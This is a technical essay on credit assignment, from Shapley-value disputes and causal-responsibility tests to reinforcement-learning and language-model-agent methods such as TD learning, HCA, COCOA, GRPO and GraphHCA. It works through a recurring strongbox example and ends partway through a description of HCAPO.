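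Shapley values can still mislead, as an example from the later debate shows. Three teams can each spend 2 to develop the same product, which is worth 8 if at least one team succeeds. Each team has an independent 50% chance of success.

| Teams that try | Expected value | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The third team adds only 1 and costs 2. Yet if all three try, each team's Shapley share is 7/3, or about 2.3, which is more than its cost, so every team appears to have a reason to go ahead.

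The philosopher Leif Wenar questioned whether a donor who pays for a bed net deserves all the credit for saving a child, when the net's inventors and the child's mother also contributed. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) defends the counterfactual view against him. It compares paying $100 to a person or to a robot to deliver life-saving medicine. If credit is shared among people, paying the robot counts for twice as much as paying the person, though the same patient survives. Sempere had recognised a similar difficulty, since dividing credit for discovering gravity seems to require deciding whether Newton's apple was an agent.

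The post also considers four people who can each save fifty lives alone or join a rescue that saves a hundred only if all four take part. Working separately, they would save 200. According to the post, if one person's refusal would lead the others to work separately too, refusing saves 200 lives rather than 100. If the others will join regardless, that person should join, which saves 100 lives instead of 50. (The post misstates these last two figures.) This is correct for each person, but four people who all expect the others to join will still save 100 lives when they could have saved 200. They are in the same position as the two funders.

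Ord and Parfit are right that once other people's actions are settled, only the difference a person makes should affect that person's decision. Sempere is right that people who each take the others' actions as given can end up with a worse result than they could have chosen together, and that their counterfactual impacts can't be added up. Comparing the totals for all the available combinations avoids both problems without dividing them into shares. A reader commented on the 2026 post that Wenar seemed to be discussing how to assign credit, while Parfit's view is a rule for making decisions. Sempere came to a similar view in his second post, which is less enthusiastic than his earlier writing and separates coordinating from rewarding, punishing, creating incentives and attributing results.

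### Shares as explanations

Programmers use Shapley values to explain the output of machine-learning models. The players are the model's input features, such as an applicant's income and age, and the result to divide is the model's prediction. A model normally needs a value for every feature, so programmers have to simulate a feature's absence, for example by filling in random values.

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar and co-authors make two objections. First, treating features as players gives the explanations mathematical properties that may not fit what people expect of an explanation. Second, the method falls short when compared with established accounts of what people want from explanations. They conclude that the game being solved doesn't match the proposed uses of its solution, and they advise against using it except in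 narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

Later work made the mathematical objection more specific. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that features it classes as irrelevant to a prediction can have nonzero Shapley values, while relevant features can have values of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) defines a relevant feature as one that appears in at least one irreducible rule that explains the prediction. It proves that an irrelevant feature can rank above a relevant one in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

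An irrelevant feature can get a share. Suppose a program approves a loan if the applicant has collateral or a guarantor, and that half of all applicants have collateral and half have a guarantor, independently. An applicant with collateral but no guarantor gets the loan, and the missing guarantor is irrelevant because collateral alone is enough. For a random applicant, the chance of approval is 3/4. Learning first that there is no guarantor lowers it to 1/2, a change of −1/4, while learning this after the collateral changes nothing. The missing guarantor's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −1/8, and the collateral's is 3/8.

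The figure of −1/8 is misleading for somebody who wants to know why this applicant got the loan, though a defender could call it sensible because lacking a guarantor does make approval less likely for applicants in general. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the problem comes from counting sets of features that an explanation should exclude. Watson (2021), in *Rational Shapley Values*, instead tries to repair the method by using decision theory to combine shares with counterfactuals. This brings the explanation closer to a person's actual choice, since shares alone don't reflect the context in which someone wants the explanation.

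### Shares and causes

Lawyers and philosophers often ask whether a step was a cause of a result at all, which doesn't require assigning shares. Under the but-for test, a step is a cause if the result would not have happened without it. If a person opened the strongbox with only the key and the code, both steps pass. If the person took steps K, C and L, none of them passes, because the box would still have opened if the person had skipped any one of them.

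Under Mackie's 1974 theory, as Strevens (2007) states it, a step is a cause exactly when it is an INUS condition. K and C qualify because each is a needed part of a sufficient pair. L doesn't strictly qualify, because it is sufficient alone, though it would if we listed the locksmith's tools as a separate condition. Mackie's earlier account was stricter. In an example from Mackie (1965), experts who blame a house fire on a short circuit have also established that no other sufficient condition for the fire was present. By that standard, the key isn't a cause of the box's opening when the locksmith is there too.

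The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test for such cases. Under this test, a step is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. K and C pass as members of {K, C}, and L passes as the only member of {L}. Watering a plant fails, because any sufficient set that includes it would still be sufficient without it. According to Fumerton and Kress's *Causation and the Law* (2001), most scholars think Wright's analysis improves on the classic account by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré.

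All these verdicts are yes or no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree of responsibility. Their measure relies on an idea that Andreas and Guenther (2022) describe for overdetermined results: supposing that one cause was absent can reveal that the result depends on the other. The degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of changes to the actual situation that would make the result depend on the step. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five votes would have to change before any one supporter's vote decided the result, so each supporter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, no changes are needed and the degree is 1.

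When the person takes K, C and L, removing the locksmith makes the result depend on K and on C. Removing the key makes it depend on L. Each step is one change away from being decisive, so each has a degree of 1/2.

| Measure | K | C | L | What it is useful for finding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | no | no | no | whether the result needed this step, given the others |
| INUS condition | yes | yes | no, as it is sufficient alone | whether the step was a needed part of a sufficient combination |
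| NESS test | yes | yes | yes | whether the step was needed in some set that was sufficient |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | how close the step was to being decisive |
| Shapley value | 10 | 10 | 40 | how to divide the 60 |

The last two rows differ because the degree of responsibility depends only on the fewest changes needed to make a step decisive, while the Shapley value depends on the number of orders in which it is decisive. Suppose opening the box without the locksmith took five steps instead of two, and the person took all five and also hired the locksmith. Each of the six steps would still have a degree of 1/2, since removing one other step would make it decisive. But the locksmith's Shapley share would rise to 50, and each of the five other steps would get only 2. Degrees of responsibility also needn't add up to 1. In the strongbox example they add up to 3/2, so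 nobody could use them to divide the prize.

Causal responsibility also differs from blame. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the agent's expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent knows. For example, someone robs the box with the key and the code, and thinks there is an even chance that an accomplice has also sent the locksmith. The robber's degree of responsibility is 1 if the locksmith wasn't sent and ½ if he was, so the degree of blame is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 3/4.

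Parfit discusses two people who shoot a man at the same time, when either shot alone would have killed him. In 1984 he argued that each shooter acts wrongly because their acts together harm the victim. By 1988 he had rejected this and held that each shooter's guilt depends on what he intended and tried to do. If neither knew about the other, both attempted murder and are to blame for it. Sempere calculates that the Shapley value assigns each shooter half a death, which he finds counterintuitive, though he isn't sure it is wrong. On Parfit's later view, this division doesn't reduce either shooter's blame, because one person's shot doesn't change what the other tried to do.

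## How does a learning agent discover a step that pays only later?

A learning agent doesn't have the table of worths for the strongbox, so it has to discover by trial and error that the key is useful together with the code.

Suppose again that there is no locksmith and that the key and the code cost 10 each. Buying both then leaves the agent with 40, and buying only the key leaves it with −10. Suppose also that the shop sells the code only to someone who already has the key.

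### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of choices, each followed by a reward and a new situation. The table explains the standard terms, which *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) defines mathematically. In the last column, p is the probability that the agent buys the key, and q is the probability that it buys the code once it has the key.

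| Term | Meaning | In the strongbox |
|---|---|---|
| State | the agent's situation | without the key, or with it |
| Action | something the agent can do in a state | buy the next item, or leave |
| Reward | the number that follows an action | −10 for the key, 60 − 10 = 50 for the code, 0 for leaving |
| Return | the sum of the rewards from some point on | 40 from the start, if the agent buys both |
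| Policy | the probability of each action in each state | p for the key, q for the code |
| State value, V | the expected return from a state under the policy | 50q with the key, p(50q − 10) without it |
| Action value, Q | the expected return after an action, if the agent then follows the policy | 50q − 10 for buying the key |
| Advantage | Q − V | (1 − p)(50q − 10) for buying the key |

The advantage compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour. If p and q are both 0.5, buying the key has an action value of 15 and the starting state has a value of 7.5, so the advantage of buying the key is 7.5. Many methods also discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay. The strongbox examples omit this discount.

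### The value of the key depends on what the agent does next

The formula 50q − 10, where q is the chance of buying the code, is the same one that applied to a person who might not finish a plan. It gives −5 if q is 0.1 and 40 if q is 1.

An untrained agent that buys the code only one time in ten will therefore find that buying the key loses 5 on average. This estimate is correct for its current policy, and more attempts with that policy would only confirm it. But if the agent then stops buying the key, it can no longer find out that the code is worth buying. An agent can thus learn to avoid a step that the best plan needs, even if all its estimates are accurate.

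The optimal action value is the return expected after an action if the agent makes the best choices from then on. For the key it is 40, regardless of q. The two kinds of value resemble the two main views about Professor Procrastinate, though Harutyunyan and colleagues don't discuss the philosophy of action. The value under the current policy depends on what the agent would do later, as in actualism, and the optimal value depends on what it could do, as in possibilism. This is only an analogy, since neither value is a claim about what anyone ought to do.

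The learning methods Sarsa and Q-learning differ in the same way. To estimate the value of buying the key, Sarsa adds the estimated value of the action the agent actually takes next, while Q-learning adds the estimated value of the best action it could take next. If q stays at 0.1, Sarsa's estimate approaches −5 and Q-learning's approaches 40.

A learner can more safely assume that it will make the best choice later than Procrastinate can. Once Q-learning has produced accurate estimates, an agent that acts on them will buy the code when it has the key, because that is worth 50 and leaving is worth 0, so the assumption comes true. But the agent has to buy the code several times before the estimates become accurate, and an agent that rarely buys the key gets few chances to.

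### Why complementary steps are hard to find

If the steps are free, the expected prize is 60pq. Increasing p adds 60q times the increase to the expected prize, which is very little when q is small. For example, if p and q are both 0.01, raising p to 0.11 adds only 0.06, taking the expected prize from 0.006 to 0.066. If q were 0.9, the same change in p would add 5.4.

The same is true of raising q when p is small. An agent that rarely takes either step is on a plateau, where changing one probability makes no noticeable difference to the expected prize. If the key and the code each earned a separate prize of 30, the expected total would be 30p + 30q, and raising p would help just as much however small q was.

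With the costs included, the agent's expected return is p(50q − 10). Raising p now changes the return at a rate of 50q − 10, which is negative if q is below 0.2, and raising q changes it at a rate of 50p. Suppose a learner gradually adjusts each probability at a speed equal to its corresponding rate. The sum p + q then changes at a rate of 50(p + q) − 10, so it grows if it starts above 0.2 and shrinks if it starts below.

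Small differences at the start can therefore decide what the agent learns. An agent that starts with p and q both at 0.15 at first buys the key less and less often, because the key loses money. But q rises quickly enough to make the key profitable, and the agent ends up buying both. With the same learning rule and the same box, an agent that starts with p at 0.05 and q at 0.1 stops buying the key before q rises enough to make it profitable.

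Longer plans are much harder to find. If ten steps are all necessary and the agent takes each with a probability of one half, it succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, there is still about a 38% chance that it has never succeeded. Raising the probability of one step from 0.5 to 0.6 improves the odds only to 1 in 853. If any one of the ten steps were enough, the same agent would fail only about once in 1,024 attempts.

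Harutyunyan and colleagues distinguish a learning agent's problem of finding useful experience (exploration) from its problem of using that experience (credit assignment). An agent that has never opened the box has an exploration problem, and better credit assignment can't solve it because there is no success to give credit for.

### Minsky's credit assignment problem

*Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) defines credit assignment as determining how much actions contribute to outcomes. It traces the problem to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who described it in 1961. A chess player makes a very large number of decisions before winning or losing a game. Minsky asked how a learner could divide the credit for a win among those decisions.

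If an agent succeeds at a task after a million decisions, it could give each decision a millionth of the credit. Minsky thought this would work only if the decisions were independent enough, which complementary steps are not. He discussed an early machine that Friedberg designed to write computer programs of 64 instructions. Whenever a program worked, the machine became more likely to use each of its instructions again in the same place. It solved some very simple problems, but took about 1,000 times longer than random guessing would have. Minsky's explanation was that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, so crediting instructions one by one was unlikely to work.

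### Passing value backward from the code to the key

Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, doesn't wait for the final result. After each action, the agent calculates an error:

error = reward + estimated value of what comes next − earlier estimate

It then moves the earlier estimate partway toward the new figure. Suppose the agent buys both items on every attempt, starts all its estimates at 0, and corrects half of each error.

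1. On the first attempt, it buys the key. The error is −10 + 0 − 0 = −10, so its estimate for the key falls to −5.
2. It then buys the code. The error is 50 + 0 − 0 = 50, so its estimate for the code rises to 25.
3. On the second attempt, it buys the key again. The error is −10 + 25 − (−5) = 20, so its estimate for the key rises to 5.

After the first attempt, the agent has won the prize but still has a negative estimate for buying the key. It updates that estimate with the value of the code only when it next buys the key. In a chain of ten steps, the prize doesn't affect the estimate for the first step until the tenth successful attempt.

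Monte Carlo methods update their estimates after the attempt ends, using the actual return. The return after buying the key was 40, so correcting half the error moves the estimate from 0 to 20 on the first attempt. REINFORCE, a widely used Monte Carlo method, uses the return to adjust the policy directly, making each action in an attempt more likely in proportion to the total reward that followed it.

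Eligibility traces combine the two approaches. The agent keeps a trace of each recent action, and the trace fades by a factor λ (lambda) at every step. Each new error changes the estimates for these actions in proportion to their traces. If λ is 0, this is ordinary TD learning, and if λ is 1, it gives the Monte Carlo result in this example. The table shows the estimates when the agent keeps buying both items.

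| Successful attempts | Code, all methods | Key, TD | Key, traces with λ = 0.5 | Key, Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | −5 | 7.5 | 20 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 5 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 3 | 43.8 | 16.3 | 25.6 | 35 |
| 4 | 46.9 | 25 | 31.3 | 37.5 |
| Correct value | 50 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Monte Carlo looks best here only because nothing else happens in the attempt. If the agent waters a plant between buying the key and buying the code, Monte Carlo also credits the watering for the prize, and only further attempts can correct this. Random rewards along the way also affect the return, so the agent needs more attempts to average them out.

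TD learning is less exposed to this noise because it relies on estimates instead of whole returns, but those estimates can be wrong. For example, if the agent can't perceive whether it has the key, it will assign the same value to having it and not having it, so the value of the code can't pass back to the key.

Eligibility traces give recent actions more credit than earlier ones. This is often reasonable, but it fails when the important action came first. With λ at 0.9, the trace of an action 100 steps earlier has faded to about 0.00003. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out another limitation of the usual methods, that an attempt provides information only about the actions the agent took in it.

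### Paying for the key in advance

*RUDDER* (2018) handles delayed rewards by moving them to earlier steps. According to *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023), RUDDER trains an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence and keeps a memory of earlier parts, to predict the return of an attempt. It then divides the prediction among the states and actions in the sequence.

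The agent can credit each action with the change in prediction that follows it. Suppose p and q are both 0.5, and the agent buys the key, waters a plant and buys the code.

| Point in the attempt | Predicted total return | Change |
|---|---|---|
| start | 7.5 | – |
| after buying the key | 15 | +7.5 |
| after watering the plant | 15 | 0 |
| after buying the code | 40 | +25 |

The agent then learns from these changes as if they were rewards. Buying the key now brings an immediate reward of 7.5, and watering the plant brings none. The changes add up to the difference between the first and last predictions, just as marginal contributions add up when steps are added in a single order.

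This removes the delay, but the predictions still depend on the policy. If q is 0.1 instead, the predicted return is −2.5 at the start and −5 after the agent buys the key. Buying the key then gets a redistributed reward of −2.5, so the agent would still learn to avoid it.

*RUDDER* compares average learning times over 100 trials as the length of the delay varies. As the delay increases from 10 to 35, the average rises only from about 3,500 to 3,900 for RUDDER, but from 10,900 to 50,500 for Monte Carlo and from 66,000 to 383,000 for Q-learning. At a delay of 35, the standard deviation of the Monte Carlo results is larger than their average, but the difference from RUDDER is still far too large to be due to chance.

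Some later methods are simpler. IRCR gives every state and action in an attempt an equal share of the return, as in Minsky's example of a million decisions. This can still work over many attempts, because useful actions occur more often in the successful ones. RRD fits rewards for a random selection of steps to the whole return, which makes the calculation easier but somewhat less accurate.

### Judging an action by its outcome

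Hindsight Credit Assignment, or HCA, starts from the outcome. Harutyunyan and colleagues ask how much more likely an action is, once we know what happened later, than it was under the policy:

hindsight ratio = probability of the action given the later outcome / usual probability of the action

By Bayes' theorem, this equals the probability of the outcome after the action divided by the outcome's usual probability. A ratio above 1 means the action made the outcome more likely, a ratio below 1 means it made the outcome less likely, and a ratio of 1 means it made no difference. Stegenga proposed a similar ratio for instrumental reasons, but compared attempts that reach the end with attempts that don't.

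Suppose the agent buys the key on 20% of attempts and then buys the code on half of those, so the box opens on 10% of attempts. It also waters the plant on 30% of attempts, whatever else it does.

| Action | Usual probability | Probability if the box opened | Hindsight ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| buying the key | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| not buying the key | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| watering the plant | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

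HCA multiplies each later reward by the ratio for the action. The reward of 50 for the code comes on 10% of attempts and the ratio for buying the key is 5, so the key's value is −10 + 0.1 × 5 × 50 = 15. This equals 50q − 10 when q is 0.5. The calculation uses all attempts, including those in which the agent didn't buy the key, so a single attempt can provide information about every available action. In practice, the agent doesn't know the ratios, so it trains a model that uses the state it was in and what happened afterwards to guess which action it took.

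Harutyunyan and colleagues tested HCA on three small tasks, averaging 100 runs of each method. In one, the agent's first choice determined whether it got a reward or a penalty at the end, but the states in between looked the same either way. A standard method that updated its estimates from states three steps ahead couldn't learn the task, because those states gave no information about the first choice. Using full returns solved this, but performance worsened when the states in between gave random rewards. The version of HCA that used later states was least affected by this noise. A version that used the total return did about as well as the standard method, because it also had to learn the pattern of the noise.

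### The key-to-door experiment

Researchers often test credit assignment with key-to-door tasks, which have the same structure as the strongbox. The agent can pick up a key, then does something unrelated for a while, and later needs the key to open a door. *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) used such a task to show a weakness in HCA and to test an alternative called COCOA (Counterfactual Contribution Analysis).

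The agent moves along a one-dimensional track. It can pick up the key in the first time step, then collects apples whose rewards vary at random, and finally reaches the door, where it collects a treasure if it has the key. In the main experiment the door is 100 steps from the key. Having the key at the start makes exploration easy, so the task mainly tests whether the agent can connect the treasure with the key despite the random rewards from the apples.

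HCA fails at this because the agent's state includes whether it has the key. Suppose the agent picks up the key half the time, and in one episode it picks up the key and later gets an apple. Its state is then "has the key and is at the apple", which it can reach only by picking up the key. The hindsight ratio for picking up the key is therefore 1/0.5 = 2, so HCA gives that action credit for the apple. These false credits make the credit for the treasure hard to detect. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, a slightly simplified version of HCA gives the same result as REINFORCE.

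COCOA conditions the hindsight ratio on the reward, or on learned features of the object that provides it, instead of on the later state. It then subtracts 1 from the ratio, so an irrelevant action gets a coefficient of 0. Apples are equally likely with and without the key, so picking up the key gets no credit for them. The treasure requires the key, so for the treasure, picking up the key gets a coefficient of 2 − 1 = 1 and leaving it gets 0 − 1 = −1.

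Meulemans and colleagues first gave each method the correct ratios or values, calculated from the rules of the task. COCOA learned to collect the treasure almost immediately, as did a method with perfect action values. HCA did barely better than REINFORCE, and neither learned to pick up the key consistently in the available attempts. The methods then had to learn their own models. Over 30 runs with different random seeds, COCOA still needed fewer attempts to learn than its competitors, while HCA outperformed only REINFORCE. When the researchers moved the key and the door farther apart, the other methods collected less of the treasure, but COCOA's results stayed fairly stable.

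When one kind of apple gave the same reward as the treasure, the version of COCOA that identified outcomes by the size of the reward did noticeably worse, because it couldn't distinguish that apple from the treasure. The version that used learned features still did well.

COCOA compares how likely an outcome is after different actions. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) addresses the more specific question of what would have happened on a given attempt if the agent had acted differently and everything else had stayed the same. Suppose the shop has the code in stock on only half of all days. Before the attempt, buying the key gives the agent at most an even chance of the prize. But if the shop did have the code that day, the question becomes what buying the key would have achieved with the code in stock.

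### What followed

RUDDER, HCA and COCOA have not replaced the older methods. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) still describes TD learning with λ-weighted returns as the most common approach. The paper also identifies a problem with COCOA, which uses hindsight only for later rewards and credits the reward immediately after an action as REINFORCE does. If these immediate rewards are noisy, the noise can overwhelm the useful information.

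They demonstrate this with a task in which only the first of 50 choices matters. The right choice earns 0.02 at the end and the wrong one −0.02, but at every earlier step the agent gets a random reward of either −0.08 or 0.12. The first choice changes the return by 0.04, while the random rewards have a combined standard deviation of about 0.7. An agent that only compared average returns would need roughly 2,500 attempts with each choice before the difference was twice its standard error. COCOA learned much more slowly than their corrected method, R-HCA, even when both had a perfect hindsight model.

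Ramesh and colleagues then varied the delay and the noise separately. In their game, a fruit falls for 39 steps and the agent must catch it with a paddle, but the paddle stops responding after a set number of steps. Random rewards arrive as the fruit falls. They compared R-HCA with an actor-critic, a standard method that learns both a policy and estimates of state values.

When the random rewards were large and the paddle responded only for the first four steps, R-HCA did well and the actor-critic failed almost entirely. The actor-critic became competitive if the paddle worked until the end. When the random rewards were smaller, the actor-critic did best at nearly every delay. It also did far better than the hindsight methods in Lunar Lander, a standard test in which the agent gets frequent rewards for flying well. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that these rewards depend on too many factors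 for a hindsight model to identify the responsible action. Their results support using hindsight methods when there is both a long delay and a lot of noise, and standard methods otherwise.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) adapts the Shapley value to reinforcement learning to divide credit for a result among actions. Under its criteria, actions with no causal effect should get no credit, actions with an effect should get some, and the credits should add up to the return minus a baseline. By its assessment, COCOA meets only the first criterion.

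The strongbox shows how an action can affect the outcome and still get zero credit. If the agent always buys the key, the probability that it bought the key is 1 both before and after we learn that the box opened. The hindsight ratio is therefore 1 and COCOA's coefficient is 0, although the agent couldn't have won the prize without the key. This doesn't harm learning, because the agent already buys the key every time. But the coefficient would mislead someone who asked how much the key contributed to the prize.

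*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) takes a simpler approach, giving credit only to the steps it marks as "bookmarks". In its simplest form, it identifies these steps by counting how often events occur, so it doesn't need a learned model of what would have happened otherwise. Counting makes the test for bookmarks exact, but the test applies to fewer kinds of task.

Much of the recent research concerns agents built on language models. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on long tasks for such agents. It finds that a single reward at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by creating signals for individual steps. Another survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), describes how hindsight and counterfactual methods have carried over to these agents. It cautions that the outcome of an attempt isn't enough to tell whether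 an action contributed to it or the agent was lucky.

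## How is credit assigned to single steps in language-model agents?

At each step of a task, a language-model agent reads what its environment shows, such as a page of an online shop, and writes an action as text, such as a search or a click. Often its only reward is an outcome reward at the end of the attempt, 1 for success and 0 for failure. A common training method then gives every step of the attempt the same credit. Proposed fixes differ most in how they treat a useful step in a failed attempt, such as getting the key when the agent never got the code.

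### One score for the whole attempt

Estimating state values normally requires training a second model, which is expensive when the first is a large language model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) avoids this by having the agent attempt the same task several times and comparing the results:

credit for every step = (reward of the attempt − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

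Suppose an agent tries to open the strongbox eight times. The steps are free, there is no locksmith, and the shop sells the code only to someone who has the key. The agent gets the key in four attempts, and in two of those it also gets the code and opens the box. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every step in the two successes gets a credit of 1.73, and every step in the six failures gets −0.58.

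If the agent watered a plant during a successful run, that step receives a credit of 1.73, as much as getting the key. If the agent got the key but not the code, getting the key receives −0.58, the same as leaving the shop with nothing. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how GRPO can penalise useful actions in failed runs and reinforce unhelpful ones in successful runs.

Over many attempts these errors tend to cancel. In this group, getting the key receives an average credit of (2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58)/4 = 0.58, so the agent becomes more likely to get it. If the agent watered the plant in one success and three failures, the credits for watering add up to zero. But if it happened to water the plant only in the successes, GRPO would make watering more likely even though it doesn't help.

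*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out another problem. GRPO compares every step with the average result from the start of the task, even though the agent's chance of success changes along the way. In this example, an agent that has the key succeeds half the time, so 0.25 is no longer the right baseline for judging its next choice.

GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If the agent takes each of the two steps with probability 0.1, it succeeds in 1% of attempts, and about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success.

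### Fresh attempts from the middle of a task

VinePPO uses the most direct fix. It returns to an intermediate point, lets the agent continue from there several times, and uses the success rate as the value of that point. A step's credit is then the change in the estimated chance of success from before the step to after it. In the group of eight, the key raises that chance from 0.25 to 0.5, so its credit is 0.25 even in the attempts where the code didn't follow.

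The extra attempts take a lot of computation, which *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes is true of sampling methods in general. Complementary steps require even more attempts. If the key raises the chance of success from 0.01 to 0.1, a hundred continuations from each point estimate the difference of 0.09 with a typical error of about 0.03. The environment must also allow a return to the same point, which is easy if the agent is writing a proof but not if it has just bought something from a real shop.

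### Comparing actions taken in the same state

GiGPO reuses the attempts that GRPO collected. It finds steps that different attempts took from the same state and compares the rewards that followed them, discounting later rewards. It then adds this step credit to the GRPO credit.

The credit a step receives still depends on what happened later in the same attempt. Wang and colleagues give an example from WebShop, a simulated online shop in which agents look for products that match a description. In two successful attempts, the agent clicked on the correct flavour of a meat snack. One attempt took 8 steps and the other took 23, because the agent browsed unnecessary pages. GiGPO gave the same click a credit of 3.33 in the short attempt and −1.51 in the long one.

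AdaStep keeps GiGPO's comparison but multiplies it by a weight that depends on the state:

weight = variance in reward due to the choice of action / total variance in reward

The weight is close to 1 when the choice made in a state largely determines the outcome, and close to 0 when later events determine it. In the snack example, this weighting changes the two credits to 1.07 and 0.35.

Suppose again that the agent takes the key and the code with a probability of 0.1 each. The formula gives the code a weight of 1, because getting it settles the outcome. The key's weight is only 0.0009/0.0099, or about 0.09, because the agent usually fails even after getting it. This is statistically sensible, since one failure is weak evidence about the key when the code rarely follows. But it means that AdaStep relies mainly on the coarse GRPO credit for the first of two complementary steps until the agent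 has learned the second. If the chance of getting the code rises to 0.9, the key's weight rises to about 0.89.

In another example, the weight reduced the credit for a useless step but didn't remove it. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the agent had to put a cooled pot on a stove. It cleaned the pot, which doesn't cool it, but still went on to succeed in one of four attempts. GiGPO gave the cleaning in that attempt a credit of 4.13, and AdaStep reduced this to 0.86.

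*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes GACA, which mixes the same two kinds of credit according to how surprising each response was. A response's surprise is the average negative log-probability of its words, divided by the average for the whole attempt. The share of step credit is 0.5 plus a quarter of its surprise, capped at 1.

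For example, suppose an agent succeeds by getting the key, watering the plant and getting the code, actions it takes with probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. If each action is a single word, the key and the code each get 87% step credit and the watering gets 52%. But surprise is only a rough guide to importance, because the watering would also get a large share of step credit if the agent rarely did it, and the key would get a small share if the agent always got it.

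### Success potentials

GraphHCA pools what happened after a state was reached, so that a step no longer depends only on its own attempt. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, start from the hindsight ratio, which compares an action's probability given the outcome with its usual probability. If every action has a fixed result and the chance of success depends only on the current state, Bayes' theorem reduces this ratio to

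chance of success from the next state / chance of success from the current state

A step's credit is the logarithm of that ratio. To estimate the chances, GraphHCA combines the group's attempts into one graph and merges identical states. The value of a state is the average value of the states that followed it, multiplied by 0.95 so that detours lower the value. Finally, GraphHCA takes each step's credit, subtracts the average credit of all steps taken in the same state, divides by the standard deviation of those credits, and adds the GRPO credit.

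The table shows the results of applying four of these methods to the group of eight attempts. In GiGPO and GraphHCA, GRPO credit and step credit have equal weights.

| Step | GRPO | GiGPO | AdaStep | GraphHCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| getting the key, when the code followed | 1.73 | 3.46 | 2.31 | 2.73 |
| getting the key, when it didn't | −0.58 | −1.15 | −0.77 | 0.42 |
| leaving without the key | −0.58 | −1.15 | −0.77 | −1.58 |
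| getting the code | 1.73 | 2.73 | 2.73 | 2.73 |
| leaving with only the key | −0.58 | −1.58 | −1.58 | −1.58 |

GRPO, GiGPO and AdaStep give taking the key in a failed attempt the same credit as leaving without it, because both were followed by a reward of 0. GACA does too, because the two numbers it combines are both −0.58. GraphHCA gives taking the key positive credit because other attempts that reached the same state went on to succeed. All these methods reward taking the key on average, but in a small group of attempts, GraphHCA depends less on chance to do so.

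GraphHCA's formula uses an average, so a state's value depends on what the agent usually does next. Zhu and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the best continuation. On ALFWorld, success fell from 95.7% with the ordinary average to 90.1% when only the best continuation counted. This suggests that, at least in this setting, an agent that rarely gets the code shouldn't yet value the key as if it always got the code.

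### Equal or unequal credit for the key and the code

If the agent takes each step with probability 0.1, its chance of success is 0.01 at the start, 0.1 once it has the key and 1 once it has the code.

| Measure | Key | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in the chance of success | 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.90 |
| Logarithm of the ratio | log(0.1/0.01) = 2.30 | log(1/0.1) = 2.30 |

The second row uses GraphHCA's definition, which replaces any chance below 0.01 with 0.01 to keep the logarithm finite. This doesn't change the result here because the starting chance is exactly 0.01. The factor of 0.95 makes the credits slightly unequal, at 2.25 and 2.35.

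However, once GraphHCA has compared steps from the same state, the key and the code would get equal credit even without the logarithm. In each state the agent takes the useful action 10% of the time and a useless one the other 90%. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the useful action a credit of 3, whatever the two original numbers were, so plain differences would also give 3 for both the key and the code. The logarithm can affect the final credits only if actions from a state lead to at least three different chances of success.

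The credits of 0.09 for the key and 0.90 for the code are the correct advantages under the agent's current policy, and they lead to equal amounts of learning even though the key's credit is ten times smaller. In a hundred attempts, the agent gets the key about ten times and the code about once, so the total credit is 10 × 0.09 = 0.9 for the key and 1 × 0.90 = 0.9 for the code. The totals should be equal because making either step slightly more likely would raise the success rate by the same amount. Giving both steps the same credit each time they occur would give the key about ten times as much in total. That may speed up learning by making the agent reach the second choice more often, but it isn't a more accurate measure of the key's contribution.

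### Asking the model which steps mattered

The original hindsight method trains a separate model to infer which action led to an outcome. HCAPO, the method of Tan and colleagues, has the language model do this itself:

1. It adds the successful final state to the model's input and calculates how probable the model now finds each action it took.
2. It divides each probability by the average for the attempt.
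3. It multiplies the result by the discounted reward, normalises it, and adds it to the GRPO credit.

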